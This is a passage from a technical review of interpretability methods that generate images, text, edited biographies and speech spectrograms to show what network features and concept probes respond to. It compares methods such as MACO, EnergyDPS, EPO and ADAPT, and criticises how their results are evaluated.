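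A search that starts from random pixels has the same problem. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (*Feature Visualization*, 2017) got noise even when they tuned the step size carefully. After many steps, the picture showed some of what the unit detects, but it was dominated by high-frequency patterns, in which brightness alternates every few pixels. They don't fully understand the cause, but they trace part of it to layers that move across the picture more than one pixel at a time. Working backwards through such a layer gives large slopes at some pixels and small ones at their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern.

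### Random shifts and waves

One remedy is a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses noise but also edges. Another is to transform the picture at random between steps, as in the search for the car image. This suppresses noise that alternates from one pixel to the next, because a shift by just one pixel puts each bright dot where the slopes require a dark one, turning a gain of 1.5 into a loss of 1.5. Olah and colleagues shift the picture by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and then shift it again by up to 8 pixels.

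These remedies are still in use. *SALVE* (2025) combines the neighbour penalty with random transformations to build pictures for the latents of a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many. The transformations favour patterns that activate a latent from anywhere in the frame, which may be one reason such pictures often repeat the same motif.

Olah and colleagues also make the search adjust waves instead of pixels. Any picture is a sum of waves, from slow changes in brightness across the whole frame to fine ripples. Their program scales the waves so that a step changes the broad ones more than the fine ones. The search can still reach every picture, but the change affects which one it reaches first. The researchers could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or also leads to different results. With all other constraints switched off,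 it still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns.

Even a clear picture may show only part of what a unit responds to. One of the researchers' pictures had eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. When they built several pictures at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, and the main feature the pictures had in common was the texture of fur. The dataset examples for this unit included a spoon with a similar texture and colour. However, the reward for difference can add unrelated details, such as eyes.

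### Fixing the strength of each wave

These methods work less well on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used the wave method to build ten pictures for each of the 1,000 classes of a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a set of patches. On average, the pictures had far more energy in the high frequencies than photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection for training such networks. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG. They also note that high-frequency patterns are less common in networks trained to withstand small malicious changes to their input.

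Their method, MACO, treats the two properties of a wave separately. The magnitude is the wave's strength, and the phase determines where its crests lie. MACO fixes each magnitude at its average over natural photographs and lets the search change only the phases:

**x** = F⁻¹(*r* · e^(iφ))

Here *r* holds the fixed magnitudes, φ holds the phases, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into a picture. The search adjusts only the phases because people recognise objects mainly by phase. This halves the number of values to adjust, and the search needs only two random transformations, cropping and added noise.

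Fel and colleagues tested the pictures on six other classifiers. Depending on the classifier, 82% to 97% of the MACO pictures built for ResNetV2 received the intended label, compared with 20% to 64% for the older wave method. For the vision transformer, the ranges were 48% to 84% for MACO and 25% to 62% for the older method. The researchers also asked 174 people which of two copies of a photograph, each with a different part hidden, would activate a unit more strongly. People who had seen MACO pictures for the unit chose correctly more often than those who had seen pictures from the older method. The older pictures made no significant difference compared with no pictures.

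The fixed magnitudes rule out some pictures. The magnitude at frequency zero is the average brightness, so MACO as defined above cannot show a concept by making the whole picture lighter. It cannot show overall blur either, because blurring reduces the magnitudes at high frequencies. Fel and colleagues concede that showing a spurious cue may require a picture with an unnatural spectrum. When they removed the random crops and noise in a test on FlexiViT, another vision transformer, the response of the target class rose from 5.05 to 11.7, but the pictures became less like real photographs on both of their measures.

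A picture can be bad because of the units it was built for, even if the prior is good. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, used MACO to build pictures for the six internal units that contributed most to a classifier's prediction. They then tested whether the pictures preserved the information behind that prediction. Top-1 accuracy was 0.92 for ResNet50 but only 0.11 for a vision transformer. When they built pictures for the latents of a sparse autoencoder instead, the transformer's score rose to 0.99, while ResNet50's fell to 0.83. The prior was the same throughout, so the choice of units caused the transformer's low score. A picture for a badly chosen concept vector can fail in the same way.

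### Searching in an autoencoder's code

Hammersborg and Strümke avoid pixel noise by adding *s\** to a picture's code, the short list of numbers that their encoder E produces and their decoder D turns back into a picture:

*s* ⊙ *s\** = D(E(*s*) + *s\**)

The decoder has learned to produce pictures like those in its training data, so it cannot produce most patterns of pixel noise. The distance term, ‖D(E(*s*) + *s\**) − *s*‖, is normally above zero even when *s\** is zero, because an autoencoder rarely reproduces a picture exactly. A fair comparison is therefore between the result and D(E(*s*)), since comparing the result with *s* can make the autoencoder's own errors look like part of the concept.

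Their first experiment uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a concept they call "loopiness". 0, 6, 8 and 9 count as having a closed loop, and the other digits do not. The search succeeded for every digit they show, but most of the resulting pictures look very different from the originals. The labels may explain part of this, because they depend on the digit, not on how it was written. For example, a 4 with a closed top counts as having no loop, and a 6 left open counts as having one. A probe trained on these labels can do well by recognising the four digits, and then the surest way to raise its output is to turn the picture into one of them.

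Another problem with this experiment is that Hammersborg and Strümke probe the autoencoder itself, so the probe reads the same code from which the decoder draws the picture. If the search turned a 1 into a 0 instead of adding a small loop to the 1, the picture would not show why. The code might represent loops only as parts of whole digits, which would be a finding about the representation. Or the decoder might be unable to draw a 1 with a loop because its training digits included nothing like it, which would be a limit of the prior.

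A weaker form of this problem affects the generator that Nguyen and colleagues describe. Its developers trained it to turn activations of CaffeNet, an early image classifier, back into images, and then used it to visualise CaffeNet's own units by searching over codes of 4,096 numbers. The images look much like the real photographs that activate each unit most strongly, which makes them realistic but limits their variety.

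In their second experiment, Hammersborg and Strümke keep the network and the prior separate. The network is a classifier trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The probe reads one of the classifier's intermediate layers, and an autoencoder supplies the code. The concept is the lightness of the garment, which they define as the ratio of non-black pixels to pixels above a certain brightness. This ratio falls as a garment gets lighter, so they presumably mean the inverse.

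The search again succeeded for every garment shown, but the same garment came out very differently when λ₂ was 0.1, 0.75 and 5.0, with λ₁ held at 1. The objective doesn't determine which of these pictures is correct. Hammersborg and Strümke suggest generating many pictures with different weights, since each takes little computation. A change that appears at all three weights would be better evidence about the probe than one that appears only at 0.1, where staying close to the original counts least.

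As with chess, a program could compute both concepts directly from the resulting image, by counting the bright pixels in a garment or the background areas that a digit's ink completely encloses. Hammersborg and Strümke report neither count.

### From altered activations back to pictures

*FeatInv* trains an add-on that lets a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion create a picture from a layer's activations. The picture should produce similar activations when the network processes it. The method uses the last layer whose activations still correspond to positions in the input picture. For ResNet50, these activations form a 7-by-7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. Each network needs its own add-on, which took 45 to 60 hours to train on two graphics processors.

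They tested the method on two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and the newer ConvNeXt, and on a vision transformer, SwinV2. For each network, they reconstructed 10,000 ImageNet photographs from the network's activations. They then checked whether the class that the network ranked first for the original also ranked first, or in the top five, for the reconstruction. As a baseline, they gave the generator only the name of a class and its broader category, and counted how often the network recognised the class in the resulting image.

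| Network | Cosine similarity of activations | Same class: top five (first) | Class name only: top five (first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.40 | 87% (63%) | 89% (68%) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 94% (76%) | 92% (71%) |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 95% (81%) | 93% (72%) |

The class matches show mainly that the pictures are recognisable examples of their classes. For ResNet50, a baseline generator that received only words produced slightly more matches than one that received the network's activations. Pictures made from ConvNeXt's activations also matched ResNet50's choice more often (92%) than pictures made from ResNet50's own activations.

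The cosine similarities, which would be 1 for activations pointing in the same direction, are better evidence. They fell to between 0.09 and 0.18 when the researchers averaged the activations over the grid before passing them on, so the full method does use the layout recorded in the activations. But a similarity of 0.40 corresponds to an angle of about 66 degrees, so the generator could still have supplied many of the details.

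To show a concept, the researchers reduced its part of the activations to 25%. They compared the pictures generated before and after the change, using five random seeds, and took the median difference at each pixel. For photographs of the indigo bunting, a small bird, three concepts in ConvNeXt corresponded to the sky or background, the bird's head and breast, and the branches and leaves. Weakening a concept worked better than strengthening it. The researchers suspect that strengthening can produce activations larger than any in the add-on's training data. They would like a way to detect such cases, because the generator still produces a picture from them.

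### What a natural prior puts into the picture

Olah and colleagues arrange the remedies by how strongly they constrain the search, from no constraint at one end to dataset examples at the other. Weak constraints avoid misleading correlations but give pictures further from real use. Strong constraints give realistic pictures that may contain correlations from the data. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, give this trade-off a mathematical form. They replace the single best picture with a random sample in which picture **x** has the probability

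*q*(**x**) ∝ *p*(**x**) · exp(β *s*(**x**))

Here *p* is the probability of the picture among natural pictures, *s* is the activation of the feature under study, and β sets the weight of the activation. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this one is closest to that of natural pictures, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Their method, EnergyDPS, approximates *p* with a diffusion model and pushes each generation step towards a higher activation.

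The formula also shows how a prior can add a road to a car. Suppose that 99 out of 100 natural photographs of cars show a road and one shows a showroom, and that a feature responds only to the car. Then *s* and exp(β*s*) are the same for both kinds of picture, so the samples keep the natural ratio of 99 to 1 for every β. If the feature also responded to asphalt, so that *s* was higher by 1 for the pictures with roads, the ratio at β = 1 would be about 269 to 1. Nearly every sample would show a road in both cases, so a handful of pictures would not be enough to tell the two features apart.

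Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on 100 sparse features from a layer of DINOv3, a recent image model. Four human raters scored how clearly each method's pictures shared a concept. At similar activation levels, EnergyDPS averaged 2.92 out of 4, MACO averaged 1.92, and DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt and lets a diffusion model draw the result, averaged 1.95. These ratings measure clarity, and pictures can clearly share something that came from the natural-image prior. The researchers acknowledge that such a prior may favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the model.

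In another test, they added a second goal to the search. The pictures also had to score highly against a fixed text prompt on CLIP, a model that rates how well pictures and texts fit together. Across four pictures, the CLIP score rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the pictures changed a great deal, but the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. Very different pictures can therefore activate a feature about equally, and the other terms in the search determine which of them appears.

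Other recent methods make their images look natural in different ways. *DEXTER* (2025) optimises a text prompt for an unchanged Stable Diffusion so that the picture it generates activates chosen units of a classifier. Zhou and colleagues object that such methods can show only what a prompt can express, and that many features have no obvious description in words. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualises features inside a diffusion model. It searches the compressed code that the model operates on, starting from a picture generated with the same feature strengthened. Any resemblance between the result and the starting picture may therefore be left over from the start. Repeating the search from an unrelated picture could test this.

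In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) take their prior from real photographs. They search for an image whose activations in several layers follow the same distribution as those for a set of reference photographs, such as pictures of the target class, rather than one that maximises a response. They tested the method on ResNet50, DenseNet121, ConvNeXt and two large vision transformers. For ResNet50, CLIP recognised the class in 67% of VITAL's pictures, compared with 69% for real photographs and 13% for MACO. In a study, 58 people also gave VITAL's pictures better ratings and described them more accurately.

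MACO did much worse here than in the tests by Fel and colleagues. ResNet50 recognised only 29% of the MACO pictures built for its own classes. The two tests used different networks and picture sizes, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but success on one network is a poor guide to success on another.

Reference photographs can introduce correlations directly. If the photographs show cars on roads, matching their activations requires road as well as cars. Görgün and colleagues, who give the example of grass around animals, address this by weighting each activation by its relevance to the unit under study. For a unit that detects ears, this kept the activations for the ear and suppressed those for the background. The weighting helps if the unit ignores the background, but it depends on a separate method for estimating relevance, which can itself be wrong.

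### Repeating the search with another prior

Researchers can repeat a search with a different prior to see which details change. Each search should aim for the same probe output, because a picture with a weaker response might lack a detail for that reason alone. The priors should also be of different kinds. Two diffusion models trained on similar photographs will both tend to put roads under cars, so a road in both pictures would be weak evidence that the probe responds to roads. A generator and a search over pixels with random transformations would be a better pair.

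If road appears in both sets of pictures, it probably raises the probe's output. If it appears only with the generator, the generator is the more likely source. The second inference is weaker, because a search over pixels may fail to assemble something the probe responds to, as may have happened with the scattered bell pepper. Replacing the road in the generated picture with several other backgrounds and measuring the output again can help. If the output hardly changes, the road was not needed.

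With a method like EnergyDPS, a researcher could also change the prior on purpose, for example by training the diffusion model on photographs in which half the cars stand in showrooms. Images generated for the feature that responds only to cars would then show roads and showrooms equally often at any β. For the feature that also responds to asphalt, roads would appear about 2.7 times as often as showrooms at β = 1, and about 20 times as often at β = 3.

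For the MNIST experiment, the check requires a second autoencoder. The probe would stay on the first autoencoder's code, while the search would run through the second's. The second would need to be trained on a wider range of drawings, including digits with added loops, so that the search could add a loop to a 1 if the probe responded to that small change. If it were trained only on the same digits as the first, it might also be unable to draw a 1 with a loop.

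## Text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a list of numbers, called the token's embedding, and calculates everything else from these lists. An embedding can change slightly, as a pixel can, but the points between two tokens' embeddings don't correspond to any token, so the text itself can't change gradually. A chess position can't change gradually either, but a square can hold at most 12 kinds of piece, whereas each place in a text has tens of thousands of possible tokens.

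### Why rounding to the nearest token fails

The simplest approach lets the search move the embeddings freely, then rounds each one to the nearest token. Suppose each embedding has two numbers and an internal feature's response is their product. One token lies at (4, 0) and another at (0, 4), so both give 0. Halfway between them, at (2, 2), the response is 4, and a search that stops there looks successful. Rounding to either token brings the response back to 0. A third token at (6, 1) would give 6, but it is further from (2, 2) than the other two, so rounding doesn't pick it.

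Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, tried to adapt the methods for images to BERT, Google's 2018 language model. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, cite that work as evidence that rounding can leave only a weak response, and say that a common alternative, Gumbel-softmax, did not work for BERT either. Gumbel-softmax feeds the network random mixtures of tokens that gradually settle on one token per position. It had worked better on a smaller model, where Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, found short word sequences that excited neurons more strongly than those from a simple search of a corpus.

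Some neurons may not correspond to any clear piece of text. Baeumel (2023) reports in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons Using Feature Textualization* that individual BERT neurons do not represent clear-cut units such as words.

### Swapping one token at a time

Later methods use only real tokens and calculate slopes just to decide which swaps to try. The basic version is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It runs the network on a starting prompt and calculates the slope of the response with respect to each number in each embedding. If **g** holds these slopes at one position, swapping a token with embedding **a** for one with embedding **b** should change the response by about **g** · (**b** − **a**). One backward calculation gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position. The program shortlists the tokens with the best estimates, picks some swaps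 at random from the shortlist, runs the network on each resulting prompt, and repeats the process from the best one.

We need to run the network on each candidate because the estimates can be badly wrong. In the example with two numbers, the slopes at (4, 0) are (0, 4). For the token at (0, 4), the estimated change is 0 × (−4) + 4 × 4 = 16, but the true change is 0. For the token at (6, 1), the estimate is 4 and the true change is 6. The estimate assumes the slopes stay the same all the way to the new token, which is often far away.

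In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) checked these estimates in Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. Within the shortlist, swaps with better estimates improved the response barely more often than swaps with worse ones. However, the swaps with the best estimates produced a disproportionate share of the total improvement. The slopes therefore predict the effect of most swaps poorly, but they help the search find an occasional large gain.

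### Keeping the text readable

GCG usually produces gibberish, since nothing in its objective favours ordinary language. Thompson and colleagues add a penalty for improbable text. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), looks for prompts **t** that maximise

*f*(**t**) − λ · *H*(**t**)

Here *f* is the response of the chosen feature and *H* is the cross-entropy, the average of −ln *p* over the tokens, where *p* is the probability that a language model gives each token based on the ones before it. In 12-token excerpts from the Pile, a large collection of text, the average *H* was 3.7, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 40. The researchers treat values below 6, a typical probability of about 1 in 400, as within the range of ordinary text.

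The right λ varies from feature to feature, so EPO keeps eight prompts and scores each with a different λ, from 0.1 to 10. In every round, it makes 32 variants of each prompt by swapping single tokens, as GCG does. For each λ, it then keeps the highest-scoring of all 256 variants. Every 30 rounds, it discards all prompts but one and rebuilds the set from there, which helps it escape dead ends. After 300 rounds, or about 200 seconds on one graphics processor, it returns a set of prompts with different trade-offs between response and fluency. For each of them, the search found no other prompt that was both more fluent and activated the feature more strongly.

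One example is a neuron in layer 17 of Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. The prompt "Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or" produced a response of 3.03 at a cross-entropy of 4.5. A much stranger prompt, "UCLA work, The CW incarnative ABC form currently 24 USA", produced 3.62 at a cross-entropy of 9.0. With λ at 0.1, the strange prompt scores higher, at 2.72 compared with 2.58. With λ at 1, the readable prompt scores higher, at −1.51 compared with −5.35. Both prompts mention television, and it is easier to guess that the neuron responds to television after seeing both than after seeing only the strange one.

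The search can still get stuck because it changes only one token at a time. If an important word consists of two tokens, swapping in just one makes the text less fluent and may not raise the response. Only changing both at once would help.

### The "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues studied neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B in the most detail. It responds to "for example", "i.e.", "eg", "so if" and the Spanish "ejemplo". The search also found triggers that few people would think to try, including misspellings such as "exmaple" and "Exsample", the word "example" with a line break in the middle, and doubled phrases such as "ie for example".

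The researchers take the doubled phrases as a sign that the neuron detects several phrases and responds more strongly when more of them are present. This is plausible, but the rest of the prompt also matters a lot. Two prompts ending in "so for example" produced responses of 7.34 and 10.13, while a fluent prompt ending in "(ie example, if" produced only 6.71. A proper test would keep the other words fixed and compare "ie", "for example" and "ie for example" in the same place.

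The result also depends on the random starting prompt. Across 60 runs with different starting prompts, the strongest response ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5. Nearly all the prompts with responses above about 5 contained phrases related to examples, but many unrelated prompts produced responses up to that level. A researcher whose only run ended at 2.4 could easily have misnamed the neuron, and nothing in that run would have shown that much stronger prompts existed. At 200 seconds each, 60 runs take more than three hours for a single neuron.

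Thompson and colleagues compared the prompts with the 64 strongest examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of 4, the search found prompts with responses 1 to 1.5 higher than any of these examples produced. So a response of 2.4 would have looked weak compared with the dataset examples.

Even so, the label "example neuron" describes only the neuron's strongest responses. The rest of the network also receives its weaker responses, which have many causes. For a neuron in layer 3, even the prompts that activated it most strongly had no common theme. They contained words such as "modules" and "subsystem", numbered list items and the word "depending". The search had found a stronger response from this neuron than any dataset example produced, so a strong response does not guarantee a clear interpretation.

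Thompson and colleagues also tested EPO on random directions in activation space, rather than concept vectors. For 50 directions in each of seven layers, they searched for prompts whose activations aligned with the direction. Without a limit on cross-entropy, EPO found closer matches than a scan of 100 million tokens from the Pile. When they counted only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the scan did slightly better, so EPO's advantage for these directions came from unusual text with higher cross-entropy.

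### How the methods compare

*ContextBench*, by Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), is a set of tests for methods of this kind. In one test, a method must produce fluent text that activates a given latent of a sparse autoencoder, and the results cover 102 latents from Gemma 2 2B. The researchers accept text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, with the lower limit set because very low values often come from repeating one word. The upper limit is generous, since a cross-entropy of 9 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 1 in 8,100.

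Within this range, EPO excited about 95% of the latents more strongly than the dataset examples did. It also beat GPT-4o, a commercial language model, on 97%, although GPT-4o was given a description of each latent and its dataset examples. The researchers improved EPO further by using a language model during the search. In the more successful version, the program regularly freezes the tokens that contribute most to the response, along with a few random ones, and a second model rewrites the rest as more natural text. This version beat ordinary EPO on 60% of latents and lost on 37%.

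Some of the prompts showed that a latent had been misinterpreted. Dataset examples suggested that one latent responded to recent celebrities, but the search got stronger responses with famous people from the past. Another latent responded mostly to the number "1", but its description on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents, was misleading. The search found this, while GPT-4o followed the description and wrote text to which the latent responded weakly.

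ADAPT, a method from Cardoso and colleagues, searches more thoroughly for a good starting point. It begins with single tokens, extends them with tokens to which the language model assigns high probability, and keeps the sequences that produce the strongest responses. It then chooses at random between GCG's swaps and swaps drawn from the model's predictions. It keeps three groups of prompts separate so that small variations on one early success do not displace all the other prompts.

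Their test used 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, chosen to vary in how often they respond, how many different tokens excite them, and how narrowly the response is concentrated within a text. They divided the response to each prompt by the response to the best dataset example, so a ratio above 1 means that the prompt excited the latent more strongly. In all six layers, ADAPT's average ratio was about as high as or higher than every other method's. It produced a stronger response than GCG on 70.4% of latents, than EPO on 78.6%, and than a beam search on 84.0%. The beam search only adds likely tokens and uses no slopes.

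The two studies rank the older methods differently. In Cardoso and colleagues' test, GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of latents, while in *ContextBench*, EPO beat GCG on 92.4%. This is probably mainly because *ContextBench* counted only prompts within its fluency range, which excluded most of GCG's output, whereas Cardoso and colleagues compared responses regardless of fluency. Cardoso and colleagues also point out that their version of GCG worked on six prompts independently, while EPO used part of its search on fluent variants of similar prompts. GCG is therefore the better choice only if a researcher can use gibberish.

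### Do odd prompts mislead?

Cardoso and colleagues tested whether fluency helps. They added a penalty like EPO's to GCG, at four strengths, and found that stronger penalties led to weaker responses. Three raters, one of them an author, then scored prompts for 60 latents on a scale from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). A moderate penalty did not significantly change the ratings of GCG's prompts. Without a penalty, GCG prompts that produced stronger responses tended to be rated clearer, with a correlation of 0.645, so response strength accounts for about 42% of the variation in ratings. Prompts that produced a stronger response than the best dataset example were nearly always understandable, while the pattern was less clear when responses were weaker.

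ADAPT's prompts received the highest ratings. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG did not help in these tests, but fluency may still matter, since ADAPT starts from fairly fluent text and applies a growing fluency penalty.

The ratings also measure recognition, which is easier than discovery. Before judging the prompts for each latent, the raters saw an explanation written by the researchers and a set of dataset examples, so they already knew what pattern to look for. It is much easier to find magnets in a jumble of tokens after reading that the latent responds to magnets. The scale even penalises some discoveries, since a prompt with a clear pattern that differed from the examples could get at most a 4, and one that revealed something entirely absent from them might have looked like a failure.

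The choice of latents may also have raised the correlation. The researchers drew 50 of the 60 from a set weighted towards difficult cases and added ten whose prompts had beaten the best dataset example. Adding cases from one end of a range tends to strengthen a correlation.

A harder test would show people only the prompts and ask them which of two new sentences will activate the latent more. Fel and colleagues used a test of this kind for images. If people did well, they would have learned something about the latent from the prompts. Until someone runs such a test, the ratings support using strong prompts to check an existing explanation, but they give little evidence of how well people could work out what an unknown latent responds to from gibberish.

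Even a fluent prompt can mislead if it relies on a different sense of a word. In another part of *ContextBench*, the search had to edit a sentence in a short story to make a given word a more likely continuation. EPO inserted the target word itself in eight of the 20 stories that the researchers inspected by hand. In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, the target was "rash", in the sense of hasty, but EPO added "shingles" and "fever", which made "rash" more likely as a skin condition. The target in these stories was an output word, but an internal feature that responds to "rash" in both senses would create the same problem. A reader who saw only prompts about skin might never notice that the feature also responds to hasty decisions.

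### Associations in the corpus and in the search

Cardoso and colleagues argue that their approach avoids the spurious associations of a fixed corpus because it constructs text that causes the response. For example, if most texts about cooking in a corpus are in French, a search can produce English text about cooking and show whether a latent responds to the subject or the language. A search did correct such an impression of the latent that had seemed to respond only to recent celebrities. ADAPT can also create combinations that are rare in any corpus. When the researchers searched for text that excited both a latent for Marvel films and one for magnets, the result contained "Stark magnet", after the films' hero Tony Stark.

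But the search can also add associations from the model's training corpus. ADAPT builds its starting sequences from the model's predictions, draws many of its swaps from them, and penalises text to which the model assigns a low probability. Suppose a latent responds with a strength of 5 to "car" and ignores all other words. A prompt about a car on a road has a cross-entropy of 4, and one about a car in a lake has a cross-entropy of 5. With λ at 1, their scores are 1 and 0, so the road prompt ranks higher, although the latent does not respond to "road". A natural-image prior can add a road to a picture of a car in the same way.

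As with images, repeating the search without these preferences would help show which words matter. Replacing words one at a time would be a more direct check. Thompson and colleagues do this in their visualisations, which mark each token by how far the response falls when another token replaces it.

Even a search with no such preferences would produce prompts containing a probe's spurious cues, because these cues do raise its output. A reader who takes every word in the prompt as part of the concept will be misled as much as by a corpus. Cardoso and colleagues' experiments do not test their claim directly, because they measure success by comparison with examples from a corpus. A direct test would choose latents for which two properties nearly always occur together in the corpus and measure their response to texts with only one of the two.

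### Larger models and trained probes

All these results come from fairly small models, the largest of which is Pythia-12B. Cardoso and colleagues leave larger models to future work, and a literature search in October 2026 found no newer results on them.

It also found no systematic study that used this kind of search on supervised text probes, which are trained on labelled texts. The closest is a small experiment in *ContextBench*. The researchers trained a language model to behave differently when its input described a certain kind of situation, then tried to recover the situation by search. Using the output words associated with the behaviour as the search target did not work. They then trained linear probes to recognise the situation from the model's activations and used a probe's direction as the target. With this target, EPO produced text much closer to the intended situation, and the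 text triggered the behaviour in nearly 100% of cases.

This shows that a concept vector can be a good target for a search over text. But the researchers already knew the right answer and had examples of it, so we can't tell from this result how well the search exposes a bad probe. Probes for other concepts would also need controls such as random labels.

### From an edited representation back to text

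A researcher can also edit the network's representation of an existing text and turn the result back into words, rather than search for text. *FeatInv* does the same with images. *Intervention Lens* (Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to gender in short biographies from the internet. An encoder network, GTR-base, turns a biography into a single list of numbers. The researchers edit this list, and another model, the inverter, writes a text to match. The inverter makes a first guess, then corrects it up to 20 times, each time running the guess through the encoder and comparing the result with the edited list.

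They compared three edits. LEACE changes the representations as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can predict gender from them better than by always guessing the more common one. MiMiC gives one gender's representations the same average and spread as the other's. MiMiC+ does the same, then moves them further along the difference between the two original averages.

The researchers counted words in thousands of decoded biographies to see what the edit had changed. They compared the edited biographies with ones that had gone through the encoder and inverter unedited, so that the inverter's usual paraphrasing would not count as an effect of the edit. As expected, pronouns, titles and first names changed the most. But "developer" and "managers" also became more common when the edit went from female to male, and "maternal" and "domestic" when it went from male to female.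 Biographies of doctors often lost "Dr." and gained "Ms." In one example, MiMiC+ turned the biography of a male lawyer with a general practice into that of a woman working in family law, including child custody.

People usually recognised the new gender. After MiMiC, they read 82% of the originally female biographies as male, up from 3% before the edit, and 86% of the originally male ones as female, up from 10%. LEACE, which should remove gender, did not make the texts neutral. People read 66% of the originally female biographies as male, up from 11%. The inverter has to write some pronoun, and it may default to one gender when the representation gives no indication.

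Avitan and colleagues conclude that language models encode subtle cues to gender beyond pronouns. The changed words are consistent with this, but the edit itself could produce some of them. Suppose 20% of the men in the dataset and 5% of the women are software developers, and one number in the representation is 1 for developers and 0 for everyone else. Moving from the female average to the male average adds 0.15 to this number, even in a nurse's biography. The decoded texts could then mention software more often even though the encoder stores gender and profession separately. Calculating the averages within one profession at a time would prevent this.

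The inverter may also cause some of the changes. It sometimes changes numbers and places even without an edit, and it makes texts more predictable than the originals. Classifiers trained to recognise professions from decoded but unedited biographies were right 81.5% of the time, compared with 86.4% for those trained on the originals, so decoding loses some information. Comparing edited texts with unedited reconstructions removes the inverter's average effect on each word, but not the changes it makes only when it receives an unusual, edited representation. The researchers acknowledge that they could not completely separate the inverter's effects from those of the edit.

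Changing a language model itself can have similar side effects. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) examines a model edited to place the Louvre outside Paris. In 75 sentences about the museum, the edit changed the location and also other text with no clear connection to it.

In *MUtE*, Saillenfest (2026) measured this trade-off on 628 short biographies from the same collection. When the representation was moved by the difference between the two averages, the simplest kind of concept vector, only 46% of the gendered words in the decoded texts matched the intended gender. An edit like MiMiC reached 65%, and Saillenfest's own method reached 85%, or 92% in a simplified linear version. But the more successful edits also changed more of the remaining text. On BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share, overlap with a correctly altered biography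 fell from about 61 for the simplest edit to 33 for the new method. In one example, the new method changed the pronouns correctly but also moved a college from Pennsylvania to South Carolina and invented a university.

Saillenfest says the simpler edits have higher overlap because they leave the text nearly unchanged, and sees the new method's larger changes as a sign of a deeper intervention. But some of those changes, such as moving a college, have nothing to do with gender. Most of the unwanted changes must come from the edit to the representation, not from the inverter. When the inverter received representations of biographies in which fixed rules had already swapped the gendered words, it got 98% of those words right and the overlap was 79.

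## Sound, time series and graphs

Few people can spot an unrealistic grid of sound energies, curve of engine readings or diagram of a molecule as easily as they can spot a picture that looks wrong or an edited biography that makes no sense. For sound, time series and graphs, researchers need another way to tell whether a search has produced something that could really occur.

Most of the searches in this section raise the network's own score for a class, such as the spoken word "left", rather than the output of a concept probe. In a typical classifier, this score is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations plus an offset, like the output of a linear probe, so a researcher can substitute a probe and keep the same search, prior and checks. But the results must be interpreted differently, because a class score determines the network's answer, whereas a probe may detect information that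 the network never uses. A class probability can also rise because the scores of other classes fall, which can't happen with a yes-or-no probe.

### From a spectrogram back to sound

Networks that process sound usually take a spectrogram as input. This is a grid of time against frequency, where each cell holds the energy of one frequency band during a short window. In *GAN-based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks*, Mishra, Stoller and colleagues (2019) cut recordings into windows of 1,024 samples that start every 315 samples. For each window, they compute the strength of each frequency, discard the phase and merge the strengths into 80 bands.

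To listen to a spectrogram that a search has produced, we have to reverse these steps. The grid no longer contains the discarded details, so the conversion program has to make them up. If the program is a network trained on speech, it may make the result sound more like speech than the grid justifies, or add its own distortion.

Some grids don't correspond to any sound. With these settings, each sample falls into three or four windows, so a real sound that raises one cell will usually affect its neighbours too. A search that adjusts cells separately can produce grids that break this pattern. One check is to convert the grid to sound, compute a new spectrogram from that sound and run the network on it. If the response drops sharply, it depended on something that the conversion lost or that no recording could contain. Neither of the two 2019 studies below reports this check.

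### Spoken commands

Soomro, Kanervisto and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances*, trained a classifier on 35 spoken commands. It recognised 82.75% of the test recordings. They then searched for spectrograms of each command, either by changing the cells directly or by searching the code of an autoencoder trained on speech. They started from 10,000 random inputs for each command.

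The direct search reached the intended command 96.8% of the time and the autoencoder search 92.1%. But a second classifier with the same design and training recognised the intended command in only 7.6% of the results from the direct search, compared with 67.5% of those from the autoencoder search. Most of the direct results must therefore have depended on peculiarities of the first classifier. The 67.5% is more encouraging, but two classifiers trained on the same recordings can share a spurious cue, such as a background noise that often accompanies one command.

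The researchers converted the results to sound with WaveNet, a speech generator trained on a different collection of recordings. Listeners rated the clarity of each sound from 1 ("completely unclear speech") to 5. The conversion alone limited ratings to about 4. For searches that started from noise, the autoencoder results averaged above 1.5 for 23 of the 35 commands, while the direct results did so for only one. A rating of 1.5 is still low, and the ratings may be inflated because listeners saw the intended word first, much as the raters of text prompts saw an explanation.

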